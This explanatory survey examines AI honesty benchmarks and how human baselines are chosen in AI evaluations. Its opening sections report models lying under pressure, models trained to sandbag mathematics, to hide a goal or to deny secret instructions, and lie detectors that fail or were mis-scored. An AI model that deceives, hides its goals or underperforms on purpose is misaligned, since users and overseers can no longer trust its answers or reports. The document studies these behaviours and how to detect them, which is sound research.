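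Across 27 models, the rank correlation between training compute and accuracy was 87.3%, and between compute and honesty it was −59.9%. Larger models tended to know more but lie more often under pressure. Part of the negative correlation is an artefact, since a small model without stable beliefs has nothing to contradict. When the developers removed the cases without a belief, the correlation weakened but stayed negative. When they also ran each prompt ten times and counted a lie in any run, it disappeared. The evidence that scale doesn't make models more honest is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it makes them less honest.

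The repeated runs also show that lying depends heavily on the situation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied at least once in ten runs on 42.1% of the prompts. If every prompt had the same 26.6% chance of producing a lie on each run, the figure would have been about 95%. Most of its lies must therefore come from a minority of prompts that repeatedly provoke them.

These scores are for models from early 2025 and before, so they are weak evidence about current ones. Scale Labs keeps a leaderboard for the 500 private examples, on which a model ranks below another only if their 95% confidence intervals don't overlap. LLM Stats' *MASK* page, a weaker source, lists one newer model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, at 0.510. The page describes the benchmark as a measure of lying but calls this model the leader, so the number could be a lying rate or an honesty score. Because it is so close to one half, either reading would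 put the model roughly between GPT-4o and Grok 2. *Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models* announces a five-week project by one person to rerun the test on 2026 models.

### Obedience, role-play and evasion

MASK's definition requires an intention to deceive, but its scoring doesn't check for one. The developers acknowledge this and say they built the intention into the prompts. For example, a grant proposal with invented statistics could mislead a funder, so writing one looks like an attempt to mislead. But the intention may be the user's, and the model may only be following instructions.

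Smith and colleagues, all at Google DeepMind, think some models take the test prompts for fiction. In one MASK prompt, the model is a secret service agent who has to tell the President whether someone has breached a store of classified documents. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured him that everything was secure, but its reply included stage directions such as "My face is a mask of professional calm". MASK would count this as a lie, although a novelist who wrote the same scene wouldn't be lying.

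Smith and colleagues also asked Google models whether various system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model, were likely to occur in real use. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash rated most types of MASK prompt much less plausible than a set of real ones. When asked what job the author of a MASK prompt probably had, Gemini 2.5 Pro often answered AI safety researcher. Smith and colleagues admit that asking such questions may create the suspicion, so the answers don't show that it arises unprompted. The stage directions are better evidence because nobody asked for them.

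MASK's developers anticipated some of this. They removed obviously fictional scenarios, placeholder names like "ABC Company", and claims of new evidence that might change a model's belief. They also asked GPT-4o, after it had answered, to step out of its role and say whether its answer had been true. Its replies matched MASK's labels in 83.6% of the clear cases. This is good evidence that most of the statements labelled as lies weren't honest errors. It doesn't settle whether the model was role-playing, because a model playing a part could also admit, once out of role, that its answer had been false.

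Following instructions is a weaker excuse for a false statement than playing a fictional role. A campaign staffer who misleads voters on orders is still lying to them, and a company could give a real chatbot the same orders. Adding an instruction to be honest raised the honesty score by 12.2% for Llama-2-7B and 8.8% for Llama-2-13B, so some of the lying depends on what the model has been told to do. Such lies matter to someone deciding whether to trust a chatbot that another company has configured. The role-play objection is most serious for the prompts that supply their own facts, like the one about the documents. MASK includes no neutral questions for these prompts and treats the supplied facts as the model's beliefs. If the model takes the scene for fiction, it has no belief about a real breach, so its answer can't contradict one.

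Evasion can also inflate the honesty score, because a model that dodges every question never lies and so scores 100%. In a LessWrong discussion of *The MASK Benchmark*, its developers reply that this is what they want, because the benchmark measures only lies of commission. They concede that it records omissions as evasion even when they manipulate the user, and leave measuring omissions to future work. Mahon also denies that omissions are lies. The developers' reply justifies using P(lie) to measure lying, but it does not justify using 1 − P(lie) to measure honesty, so readers also need the share of honest answers.

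### Anthropic's tests

*Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (Wang, Treutlein and colleagues, November 2025) compares ways of making models honest and of detecting their lies. It defines a lie as any statement the model believes to be false, whatever its purpose, and uses five settings in which Anthropic's models often make such statements.

| Setting | What the model does | Evidence that it knows better |
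|---|---|---|
| MASK | gives false answers under pressure | answers correctly without pressure, or has the fact in its prompt |
| Harm Pressure | picks the wrong option when the user states a harmful purpose | picks the right one when the purpose is neutral |
| Password Lock | does badly at mathematics, after training to do so | does well when the prompt contains a password |
| Secret Side Constraint | denies knowing an encrypted instruction, after training to do so | obeys the instruction |
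| Hidden goal | denies a goal that training gave it | reveals the goal under some unusual prompts |

The methods had to work without examples from the settings themselves. The researchers reasoned that honesty matters most where people can't check the answers, and a method that needs those answers couldn't be used there.

At the start, the models were honest 27% of the time on average. Wang and colleagues chose settings where the models were dishonest, and kept only the Harm Pressure questions that the model got wrong, so this figure doesn't estimate how honest Claude is. The best single method was further training on examples of a model admitting to deception. In one example, a car-repair chatbot with orders to play down safety faults confesses to them when asked. This training raised average honesty to 52%, and adding a prompt that calls for complete honesty raised it to 65%. Training on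 unrelated text had a clearly smaller effect, so the improvement didn't come simply from the models forgetting how to lie.

Results varied widely between tests, which the averages don't show. The combined method reached about 80% or more on MASK, Harm Pressure and the secret constraint. On the hidden goal, honesty training reached only 36%, though this was still higher than the 10% from prompting alone. The score may be low because the model lacks enough information about its own goal to report it.

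The simplest lie detection method was to show a model its own transcript in a new conversation and ask whether it contained anything false. This method had an average AUROC of 0.82. AUROC is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen lie higher than a randomly chosen honest reply, so 0.5 is chance. Using the model with extra honesty training as the judge raised the average to 0.88. Methods that altered or read the model's internal activations did worse.

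The judge in this method checks only for factual errors, not motives. If a model makes an accidental error and recognises it on a second reading, the detector is right to flag it under Wang and colleagues' definition, although few people would call it a lie. Some of the labels are also questionable. In the Password Lock setting, part of the evidence that the model knew its solutions were wrong came from having it write the user's next message. That message pointed out an error after 77% of the wrong solutions, but also after 40% of the right ones.

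### Liars' Bench and Varied Deception

Liars' Bench, which Kieron Kretschmar and colleagues released in the same month, also includes both models that lie because of a prompt and models trained to lie. Two well-known types of lie detector did little better than chance in many of its settings.

One of its settings is an earlier version of Harm Pressure, which uses multiple-choice questions about dangerous subjects. Cooney and colleagues used a model without safety refusals to check the labels. The model flagged the stored answer as wrong for 13% of the replies marked as honest and 34% of those marked as lies. The model makes mistakes too, but the researchers' spot checks found a similarly high error rate in the underlying questions. A detector that classified replies correctly could therefore score badly on this data, because its results would be compared with wrong labels. Anthropic's version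 of the setting had far fewer apparent errors, with one label flagged as wrong and 15 questions as possibly ambiguous.

Even a correctly labelled reply can be hard to classify. An early prompt for this setting stated that a wrong answer would stop the user from building a biological weapon, and asked for a single letter. Smith and colleagues found that Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter, then explained that it was deliberately trying to disrupt the user's plan. The model knowingly gave a false answer, but someone trying to fool the user would be unlikely to admit it.

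Cooney and colleagues built Varied Deception, a dataset of about 5,000 prompted lies, from trivia questions that the tested model answers correctly when it isn't prompted to lie. Its 64 prompts give the model reasons to lie, from direct orders to role-play. They tested four lie detectors. For one, they asked the model 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions after a statement and looked for a pattern in the probabilities of its answers. For another, they asked "did you lie?" and read the model's internal activations at the point where it replied. Across 31 models, all four detectors worked better on more capable models, with rank correlations between 0.41 and 0.71.

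This is encouraging only for lies that a prompt induces. Three of the detectors did much worse on the models trained to lie, but training wasn't the only reason. Two of them still scored at chance when a prompt alone told an ordinary model to hide its belief about the user's gender. The third, the "did you lie?" detector, kept a balanced accuracy of 0.85 on the prompted model, so its failure on the trained versions probably does come from the training.

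Small technical choices can also change a detector's measured accuracy. A 2025 study by Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that their detector caught at least 96% of lies while flagging 1% of ordinary replies. Cooney and colleagues found that the study's released code set the threshold for flagging a reply differently from the method described, and that correcting it reduced the share of lies caught to 73.2%. If one statement in 1,000 were a lie, then among 100,000 statements the corrected detector would catch about 73 of the 100 lies and raise about 1,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 15 would be real. That might be good enough for choosing which transcripts a person should read, but not for accusing a model of lying. Researchers are still trying to improve detectors, and EleutherAI's *Aletheia retrospective* describes a July 2026 competition in which 19 teams built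 them for a test inspired by Liars' Bench.

### One reply under several definitions

Two cases show how the definitions differ. In the first, a user writes "Respond incorrectly: What is the capital of France?" and the model outputs "Toronto". In the second, a model that normally answers this question correctly outputs "Toronto" by mistake.

| Definition of a lie | Obedient "Toronto" | Confused "Toronto" |
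|---|---|---|
| Mahon: believed false, and meant to be accepted as true | no | no |
| MASK, as written | no | no |
| MASK, as scored: differs from the belief given in neutral conditions | yes | yes |
| Wang and colleagues: the model generally believes it false | yes | yes |
| Liars' Bench: contradicts a belief held in some other context | yes | yes |
| Cooney and colleagues: known to be false at the time | yes | no |

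MASK's developers tried to keep prompts like the first one out of the benchmark, so the difference between its definition and its scoring should affect fewer results than the table suggests. The second case is harder to exclude because the reply doesn't show whether the model was confused.

Wang and colleagues defend their broad definition on practical grounds. It covers exactly the false statements that someone with access to the model, but no outside knowledge, could in principle expose. A developer can ignore the flags on false answers that the user wanted. Cooney and colleagues need the narrower definition because their detectors look for an internal sign of lying, and a confused model might not produce one.

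None of these tests detects the second and third ways of selling the crashed car. If a model said the bodywork was flawless, MASK would class the reply as evasive, and so pass it, because it doesn't say whether there was a crash. The other tests would pass the same reply as true. To detect such replies, a tester would have to measure what the buyer believed afterwards and show that the model had chosen its words to produce that belief.

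## Which humans "human-level" refers to

A human-level system does at least as well as people on stated tasks, and a superhuman one does better by a stated margin. To test either claim, evaluators have to choose a population, such as all adults or practising radiologists, and a statistic that turns that population's scores into a single number, such as the median or the maximum.

### Population and statistic

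These are the references that people most often have in mind.

| Reference | Population | Statistic |
|---|---|---|
| A random adult | all adults | expected score of one person drawn at random |
| Median of a trained group | people with a stated training | the score that half of them exceed |
| A stated percentile | any stated group | the score that a stated share of them fall below |
| The average expert | people with a stated qualification | mean score |
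| The best person tested | whoever took the test | highest score |
| The best person alive | everyone | highest score that anyone could get |
| A majority vote | a panel | score of the answers that most members give |
| Solved by at least one person | a panel | share of tasks on which any member succeeds |

Changing the population can matter as much as changing the statistic. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) put its model o1 in the 89th percentile of competitors on Codeforces, a website that runs programming contests. Most adults can't program, so the same performance would rank far higher among adults in general. The label "human" doesn't specify which group was used, which may be contest programmers, doctors or, in the case of the language benchmark SuperGLUE, crowdworkers.

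### Five experts and one system

Suppose five experts each answer 70% of questions correctly. Their errors are independent, so a mistake by one doesn't make a mistake by another more likely. Their mean score is 70%. If they vote, and the vote is right when at least three of them are, their score is

10(0.7)³(0.3)² + 5(0.7)⁴(0.3) + (0.7)⁵ ≈ 83.7%.

The share of questions that at least one expert gets right is

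1 − (0.3)⁵ ≈ 99.8%.

A system that scores 80% is ten points above the average expert, almost four points below the experts' vote, and almost twenty points below the share of questions that at least one expert answers correctly. It could defensibly be described as either better or worse than the experts.

Real experts have often read the same textbooks and find the same questions hard, so their errors are correlated. In every row of the next table, each expert still scores 70%.

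| Each expert's chance of being right | Mean | Majority vote | At least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% on every question, independently | 70% | 83.7% | 99.8% |
| 90% on three quarters of the questions, 10% on the rest | 70% | 74.6% | 85.2% |
| 100% on 60% of the questions, 25% on the rest | 70% | 64.1% | 90.5% |
| All five always give the same answer | 70% | 70% | 70% |

The system that scores 80% loses to the vote in the first row but beats it in the second. In the third row, the vote does worse than its average member because most of the experts fall for the same trick questions. So a tester can't work out a panel's score from its members' average score, and needs to know which questions each member got right.

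*How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?*, from the research institute Epoch AI, describes a 2025 test in which eight teams of strong undergraduates and subject experts attempted 23 problems from FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics. The average team solved 19%, and the teams combined solved 35%, counting every problem that at least one team solved. OpenAI's o4-mini, the best model on the benchmark at the time, solved 22%, which is above the average team but below the combined result. If each team had independently had a 19% chance of solving each problem, the combined result would have been about 81%, so the teams must have mostly solved the same problems.

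Epoch AI thought the fairest human score on these problems was between 20% and 30%. The average score was probably too low, because no team had experts in all four advanced subjects. The 35% figure was too high, because people got eight attempts at each problem and the model got only one.

Giving the model more attempts would make that comparison fairer, though perhaps not by much, because a model's errors are also correlated from one attempt to the next. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, OpenAI reported that o1 scored 77.3% with one answer per question and 78.0% with a vote among 64 answers. If the errors had been independent, the vote would have been right almost every time. On the biology questions, the vote scored slightly lower than a single answer. Epoch AI later ran GPT-5 on FrontierMath 32 times, and the share of problems it solved at least once seemed to level off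 below 50%.

### Why the best human is hard to estimate

A claim that a system beats "the best human" usually refers to the best person tested, and the best score tends to rise with the number of people who take the test. Suppose experts' scores follow a normal distribution with a mean of 60% and a standard deviation of 10 points, and a system scores 80%. The system would have about a 79% chance of outscoring everyone in a random sample of 10 experts, but only about a 10% chance in a sample of 100.

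| Experts tested | Expected best score | Chance that the system beats all of them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 98% |
| 5 | 72% | 89% |
| 10 | 75% | 79% |
| 100 | 85% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 92% | practically zero |

A laboratory that tests its system against five experts will probably be able to report that the system beat them all, but probably not if it tests the same system against 100 experts from the same profession.

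The average is much easier to estimate than the maximum. Its standard error is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of people, so with 100 experts and a standard deviation of 10 points, it is 1 point. The maximum has no such simple formula, because it depends on how many exceptional people there are and how good they are, and a small sample contains hardly any of them. Researchers who lack a formula often use the bootstrap, which draws new samples from the people already tested and recalculates the statistic each time. This doesn't work for a maximum because no new sample can contain a score higher than the best one observed, so the interval can't extend above that score even though the true maximum may be higher.

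Whatever the distribution of skill, if a tester draws n people at random, the next person drawn has a 1/(n + 1) chance of beating them all, ignoring ties. If the profession has N members, the chance that the sample includes its best member is n/N. For 24 people from a profession of 10,000, that is about a quarter of one percent. Most benchmarks therefore can't show that a system is "better than the best person alive". The claim makes more sense in chess, where organizers have used tournaments to find the best player for over a century.

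Luck also inflates the winning score. If five experts who would each get 70% in the long run take a 50-question test, the top score will be about 77% on average, even though the experts are equally good. The best score in a small sample therefore tends to overestimate the winner's ability, though it also tends to underestimate the ability of the best person alive. There is no reason to expect these errors to cancel.

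### ARC-AGI-2: an average of 60% and a panel at 100%

ARC-AGI-2, the predecessor of the ARC-AGI-3 games, consists of visual puzzles. The test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. When ARC Prize (2025) launched the benchmark, its results table listed two human scores, 60% for the "human panel (average)" and 100% for the panel of "at least 2 humans".

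Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) explain in *ARC-AGI-2* that the 100% follows from how they chose the puzzles. They tested 407 people on a large pool of candidate tasks and kept a task only if at least two people solved some or all of it within two attempts. Any set of tasks selected this way will have a panel score of 100%, even if no single person could solve them all. The rule also lets through some tasks that most people fail. According to ARC Prize, about nine or ten people tried each task on average. With nine people, a task that only one person in five can solve has a 56% chance of being kept.

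Two people took the private test of the older ARC-AGI-1 and scored 97% and 98%, and together they solved every task, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). *H-ARC* (2024) found that for 98.8% of the public tasks, at least one of about ten people recruited online solved the task. It notes that this share would probably rise with more people, as expected from the sample-maximum problem. ARC Prize lists the average human score on ARC-AGI-1 as much lower, at 64.2%.

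Even "the average" on ARC-AGI-2 has several values. The 60% in the launch table is for the set of tasks that ARC Prize uses to rank models. Chollet and colleagues report that people solved 62% of the test grids they attempted, including those in tasks that were later dropped. For the tasks that were kept, the average is 66% if every attempt counts equally and 75% if every task counts equally. An "attempt" was any look at a task that lasted more than five seconds, so skipping a task after a brief look could count as a failure. A system that scored 70% would be above the first three averages but below the fourth.

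In May 2025, the best models in Chollet and colleagues' results scored 3%. Google's Gemini Deep Think has since scored about 85%, which is well above all four averages and below the panel's 100%. Newer models may do better. Deep Think could fairly be called superhuman compared with the average test-taker, but the panel's score is little help in judging whether any individual could beat it.

### GPQA: experts at 65%, 70% or 100%

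GPQA tests biology, physics and chemistry with questions that are meant to be hard to answer by searching the web. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* page says that experts with PhDs score 65% and skilled non-experts score 34%, even with web access. The leading model in October 2026, GPT-6 Astra, scores 96.3%, far above both groups. By these figures, a system scoring 50% would be superhuman compared with skilled non-experts but well below experts.

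Diamond is a subset of 198 questions. According to Vals AI, another company that tests models, a question was included only if the expert validators answered it correctly and no more than one of three non-experts did. The non-experts therefore can't have averaged more than 33.3% on Diamond, so the 34% must come from a wider set of questions. The selection rule also means that the experts who validated the Diamond questions scored 100% on them.

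A baseline without this problem requires new experts. In 2024, OpenAI recruited people with PhDs to answer the Diamond questions. They scored just under 70%, according to a *Nature* report quoted by Human Progress, and OpenAI has since given 70% as the expert baseline for GPQA. So experts score either 100% or about 70% on the same questions, depending on whether the benchmark's developers used their answers to pick the questions. The new group is clearly the better reference, and Astra scores about 26 points above it.

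Hardly anyone is an expert in biology, physics and chemistry at once, so a score of 70% across all three subjects represents a group of specialists rather than a typical scientist. Someone with a PhD in one of them would probably do worse on the whole test. OpenAI also cautioned that o1 outscoring the experts it had recruited didn't make the model more capable than a PhD "in all respects", only better at some problems that someone with a PhD should be able to solve.

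### TasteVal: the best of about three experts

TasteVal, released in October 2026, uses the best human attempt as its reference. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, measure how well a system designs and interprets experiments in AI research. The system decides which experiments to run, and a separate AI model, the same for everyone, writes the code. The main score is the compute multiplier:

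multiplier = computing time the expert baseline needs / computing time the system needs,

where both have to reach the same result. If the expert baseline takes 20 hours on a graphics processor and the system takes 10, the system's multiplier is 2.

The human participants were 24 researchers who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. At least two of them attempted each of the eight tasks, and the best attempt on each task became the baseline.

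| | Compute multiplier | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 1.15–4.37 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 | 0.75–3.70 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 | 0.77–3.02 |
| Best expert attempt on each task | 1 | fixed |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 | 0.45–1.78 |

Opus 5.5 is the only model in the standard harness whose interval is entirely above 1. Its lead is smaller if we compare only the quality of the final result, regardless of computing time, where it scores 1.14 times the expert baseline.

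The models would look better against the average researcher, because this baseline compares the best human attempt on each task with the average of a model's attempts, normally six. It is a weak estimate of the best researchers in the field, because 24 people on eight tasks is only three per task. A fourth expert drawn from the same group would have a one in four chance of beating the other three on a given task. Adding one expert to each task would raise the baseline on about two of the eight tasks on average, with about a 90% chance of raising it on at least one.

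The intervals in the table don't account for this, because Jaffe and Sherburn calculated them by resampling the tasks and the models' runs while holding the human results fixed. They also report a large variance in human performance, so another expert might have raised the human baseline considerably. Their results are decent evidence that Opus 5.5 designs these experiments more efficiently than the best of about three qualified people, but they don't establish that it would beat the best people at a leading laboratory, who may not have been in the sample.

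### A definition based on acceptance rates

Saralajew, Shaker and colleagues (2022), in *A Human-Centric Assessment Framework for AI*, build the human reference into the definition itself. A lead expert L sends out tasks, each of which goes at random to either a human expert E or an AI system S. L then accepts or rejects the solution according to written guidelines, without knowing who produced it or even that an AI is involved. One of their examples is a laboratory that sends specimens to another laboratory to check its work, where either a person or a machine does the analysis. The test produces two acceptance rates:

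p_S = accepted solutions from S / tasks sent to S

p_E = accepted solutions from E / tasks sent to E.

The system is worse than the expert if p_S ≪ p_E, behaves like the expert if p_S ≈ p_E, and shows superhuman abilities if p_S ≫ p_E. The definition doesn't include a threshold for the gap, so the tester has to choose one.

It does show a limit of ordinary benchmarks. If experts wrote the stored answers and the grader accepts only matching answers, then p_E is 1, as Saralajew and colleagues note. No system can exceed that, so such a benchmark can't show superhuman performance, even if the system is right wherever the experts were wrong.

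The definition causes problems when experts disagree. Imagine that a human expert and an AI system each diagnose 100 medical cases. Sixty have an undisputed diagnosis, and on the other 40 the profession is split between two schools of thought, A and B. The expert, who belongs to school A, gets 54 of the 60 clear cases right and gives her school's answer on all 40 disputed ones. The system gets 57 of the clear cases right and gives each school's answer on half of the disputed ones.

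| Lead expert | p_E | p_S | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| From school A | 94% | 77% | worse than the expert |
| From school B | 54% | 77% | superhuman |
| Half the cases judged by each school | 74% | 77% | like the expert |

All three verdicts are about the same answers. Hiding the solver's identity doesn't help, because the lead expert is reacting to the content of the diagnosis. More precise guidelines would make the verdicts consistent, but whoever writes them would have to choose which verdict to adopt.

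Saralajew and colleagues allow E and L to be groups and suggest using the lead expert's rejections to find the labels on which experts disagree. A tester could take this further by recruiting solvers and judges from both schools and reporting the results for every pairing. The system would then count as human-level if the experts accepted its answers about as often as they accepted one another's. On the 40 disputed cases, this would not show whether the system's answers were correct, because nobody knows which school is right.

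### Choosing a reference for a purpose

When an AI system would replace a worker, the natural reference is whoever would otherwise do the job. A hospital considering automating a laboratory test should compare the system with its own technicians rather than with the world's best. If two people already check every result, the reference should be the pair. If nobody would otherwise do the test, even a system well below the average technician might be worth having, provided that its mistakes aren't too harmful.

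To improve a worker's answers, a system must be right on some questions the worker gets wrong, but it doesn't have to be more accurate overall. Suppose an expert scores 70% and a system scores 60%, with independent errors. At least one of them is right on 1 − 0.3 × 0.4 = 88% of questions, so an expert who could always tell which answer to trust would score 88%. If a second system scores 80% but fails only on questions the expert also gets wrong, the expert could never score above 80% with its help. The weaker system could therefore be the more useful assistant, although in practice the expert won't always recognise the better answer. The best test is to measure the expert's own score with and without the system, because the share of questions that at least one of them gets right is only an upper limit.

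The right reference for a safety threshold depends on which mistake would be worse. If people stop checking a system's work once it passes the threshold, a low bar is dangerous, and it would be reasonable to require the system to beat a panel of good experts. If passing triggers extra precautions against a dangerous ability, a high bar delays them too long. The average expert, or even a competent amateur, is then a better reference than the best person tested, since a system can do a lot of damage by giving ordinary skill to many people who lack it. Developers' safety frameworks treat automated AI research as an ability to watch for. TasteVal's baseline would trigger precautions against it rather late, since Opus 4.8 falls short of the best attempts, with a multiplier of 0.84, but may already have been better than the average expert.

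## The conditions under which people and systems are compared

When a system scores above the human baseline, people usually conclude that it is better than the reference group at the skill in question. Suppose a system gets 90% on a reading test and the reference group gets 85%. It follows that the system reads better than these people only if four more things are true:

1. Both sides answered the same items, or equally hard ones.
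2. The people performed near their ability.
3. The items call for the skill.
4. Both sides worked under equivalent conditions.

A five-point lead, such as 90% for the system and 85% for people, can easily depend on one difference in conditions. If the people got harder items, on which the system would have scored only 87%, the lead shrinks to two points. If the same people would also have scored 89% with better pay, they are ahead by two. Unequal conditions can also lower the system's score, for example when a harness deletes half of its notes. If the conditions were not comparable, the scores no longer support the conclusion, but the conclusion may still be true.

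### The same items

In *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023) checked how researchers had measured people on popular tests of natural language understanding (NLU). On SuperGLUE, one of these tests, the best systems had beaten the human baseline on six of the ten tasks. The table lists those six tasks, with the highest score among the five leading systems on each.

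| Task | People | Best system | Questions people answered | Hourly pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 89.0 | 92.4 | 100 of 3,245 | $23.75 |
| CB | 95.8 | 98.6 | 100 of 250 | $23.75 |
| AX-g | 99.3 | 100.0 | 100 of 356 | $23.75 |
| RTE | 93.6 | 96.0 | 500 of 3,000 | $17.00 |
| ReCoRD | 91.7 | 96.4 | all 10,000 | $3.60 |
| MultiRC | 81.8 | 89.6 | all 166 | not stated |

The systems answered every question, but on BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about a passage, people answered only 3% of them. Declerck and colleagues consider this kind of mismatch the most glaring problem with SuperGLUE's human baselines. It is less serious than it sounds, because a random sample of questions is on average as hard as the full set, but a small sample does make the human score less precise. If we treat the scores as simple percentages, the standard error of the human score on BoolQ is √(0.89 × 0.11/100),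 or about 3 points. The best system leads by only 3.4 points, so its lead could be sampling error, as could the lead on CB. The lead on AX-g is less than one question in 100.

That leaves RTE, ReCoRD and MultiRC. The lead on RTE is barely larger than sampling error would explain. On ReCoRD and MultiRC, people answered the whole test set, so the mismatch can't explain the two largest leads. For the other tasks, the benchmark's developers could easily have removed the problem by also reporting each system's score on the questions that people had answered.

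### People working near their ability

The 2,257 online workers for ReCoRD, a test of reading comprehension and common sense, earned an average of $3.60 an hour. Such workers earn a fixed amount per task, so at that rate they have good reason to hurry. By contrast, ARC Prize paid the people who tested its ARC-AGI-3 games $115 for a 90-minute session, or about $77 an hour, plus $5 for each game they completed.

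Declerck and colleagues suggest that low pay may explain part of the systems' lead on ReCoRD. This is plausible, but they cite no experiment that varied pay, and the best systems also outscored workers who earned $23.75 an hour. Differences in practice may matter as much. Developers had tuned the leading systems for these tasks, whereas many workers practised on 20 or 30 examples. ChatGPT, without such tuning, scored 86.8 on BoolQ, slightly below the human baseline. On COPA, a test of cause and effect, it scored 58.0 and people scored 100.

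A scoring rule can also make people look worse than they are. In SQuAD1.1, the answer to each question is a short piece of text from a Wikipedia article. At least three people answered each question, and one person's answer was counted as the human prediction and the others as the ground truth. If that person marked "in March 1998" and the others marked "March 1998", the answer would fail an exact-match test even if the person had understood the article. The human score therefore partly measures whether people start and end their answers at the same words. The best system scored 8.3 points higher than people, and some of that lead may come from having learned where people usually end their answers.

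SQuAD2.0 instead used the majority answer as the human prediction, and the lead there was 4.1 points. SuperGLUE pooled votes on most tasks but averaged individual scores on WiC. The choice between pooling and averaging can change a human baseline by many points even if everyone's answers stay the same.

### Items that need the skill

Some of SuperGLUE's stored answers are wrong or arbitrary. One item in MultiRC asks what causes changes in an object's motion, and counts "Mass of the object" as correct but "The object's mass" as incorrect. Understanding the passage doesn't help anyone choose between the two answers. A system trained on similar items may still do better than a person, because it can learn patterns in the annotators' mistakes.

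CB, a test of whether a claim follows from a conversation, has a pattern of this kind. The stored answer is usually "true" when the claim's wording appears in the conversation, and "false" when that wording comes after a phrase like "I don't think". In one item, a speaker doesn't think "the system is going to get fixed", and the stored answer is "false", as if the speaker's opinion showed that it won't be. A careful reader would notice that the speaker could be mistaken, and would be marked wrong.

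The task in WiC is to decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Declerck and colleagues report an experiment in which 25 people at a conference in Copenhagen answered six WiC items. The majority disagreed with the stored answer on three of them. One was "fall" in "fall asleep" and "she fell to pieces", where the stored answer is that the meaning is the same, but 17 of the 24 people who answered disagreed. The experiment shows that some human "errors" on WiC are reasonable readings, but six items are too few to show how common this is.

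A 2019 study by Nangia and Bowman of GLUE, SuperGLUE's predecessor, provides better evidence. When they kept only the items on which all five human annotators agreed, which removes most of the ambiguous ones, the gap between people and systems widened by more than three points on average. On some tasks the systems did worse on these items than on the whole test. Such items should be easier for any person or system that understands the text, so the systems had probably learned quirks of the data. Similarly, BERT, a 2018 language model, came close to human accuracy at judging whether one sentence follows from another, but dropped to chance or below on items designed so that the verbal cues it relied on pointed to the wrong answer.

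Declerck and colleagues conclude that nobody had real evidence of superhuman language understanding in 2023. They don't claim that people were better, because nobody had run a fair comparison showing that either. Their evidence concerns specialised systems that are now several years old, so it is useful for learning how to examine a human baseline but is only weak evidence of how today's models compare with people.

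### Time

Even with good items and motivated people, the time limit can determine whether people or AI systems score higher. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) cites results from Stanford's 2025 AI Index for RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering tasks in machine learning. When both sides had two hours, the best AI agents scored about four times as high as human experts. When both had 32 hours, the experts scored twice as high as the agents. The ratio of the experts' score to the agents' score was therefore about eight times as high with the longer limit.

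Depending on the time limit, a developer could truthfully report that its agents beat the experts, or a critic that the experts beat the agents. An agent can read a large codebase in minutes, while a person may spend much of the first two hours learning how it works, so a comparison with a short limit partly measures reading and typing speed. That speed matters to someone who needs a quick fix, but much less to a laboratory that wants to know whether agents could take over a month-long project.

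A time budget also doesn't specify how the time is divided. Thirty-two hours could mean one long attempt, or four eight-hour attempts with the best result kept. With four attempts, luck and variety can improve the result as well as persistence. Testers should report the number of attempts along with the total hours.

Margondai and colleagues use RE-Bench as evidence that people have an advantage on long tasks. This was fair for the agents available at the time, but they also report that the length of tasks AI systems can complete with a 50% success rate has been doubling about every seven months. Experts probably now overtake agents only on much longer tasks.

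The comparison between AI systems and students on the International Mathematical Olympiad became fairer between 2024 and 2025. In 2024, two Google DeepMind systems together scored 28 of 42 points, the silver-medal standard, but experts had to translate the problems into a formal language, and the systems computed for days. In 2025, DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think scored 35 points, the gold-medal standard, working from the problems in ordinary language and within the contestants' time limit.

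### Search engines and colleagues

In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), Nori, Daswani and colleagues, all at Microsoft, compared doctors with AI systems. They used 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The test-taker reads a short summary of a case, then asks questions and orders tests before committing to a diagnosis. A language model with the full case file reveals only the findings the test-taker asks for, and invents plausible results for tests the published case doesn't mention. Another model grades the diagnosis from 1 to 5, and 4 or more counts as correct.

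Twenty-one doctors with a median of 12 years' experience averaged 19.9%, and the best scored 41%. Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, scored 79.9% in one configuration, and its tests and visits cost $2,396 per case, compared with $2,963 for the doctors. In the paper's discussion, Nori and colleagues call this kind of result superhuman performance.

Each doctor worked alone and could not use search engines, language models or online medical references. All were generalists, who might refer such patients to a specialist in real life. They were told to complete as many cases as possible, and spent 11.8 minutes on each. MAI-DxO had one language model play a panel of five doctors, including one who challenges the leading diagnosis and another who vetoes tests that are poor value.

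The panel doesn't explain why the system beat the doctors, however. OpenAI's o3, the model inside MAI-DxO, scored 78.6% without the panel, though its tests cost far more. The older GPT-4o scored 49.3%, still above the best doctor. The systems attempted all 304 cases and the doctors only the latest 56, but this didn't favour the systems, which tended to do better on those 56.

Nori and colleagues had good reason to ban search engines, since the cases are available online, where a doctor might have found the answer, and some search engines display summaries written by AI. But because of the ban, the 19.9% measures how generalists perform from memory, which is not how they normally work. Testers could avoid this dilemma by using unpublished cases, where a search would provide medical knowledge without revealing the diagnosis.

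Other studies have compared AI systems with better-equipped doctors. In *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models*, McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues (2025) gave 302 cases from the same journal series to 20 clinicians. For each case, one clinician listed possible diagnoses unaided, then revised the list with search engines and medical references. Another did the same with AMIE, a Google model built for diagnosis. A list counted as correct if the right diagnosis was among its first ten entries.

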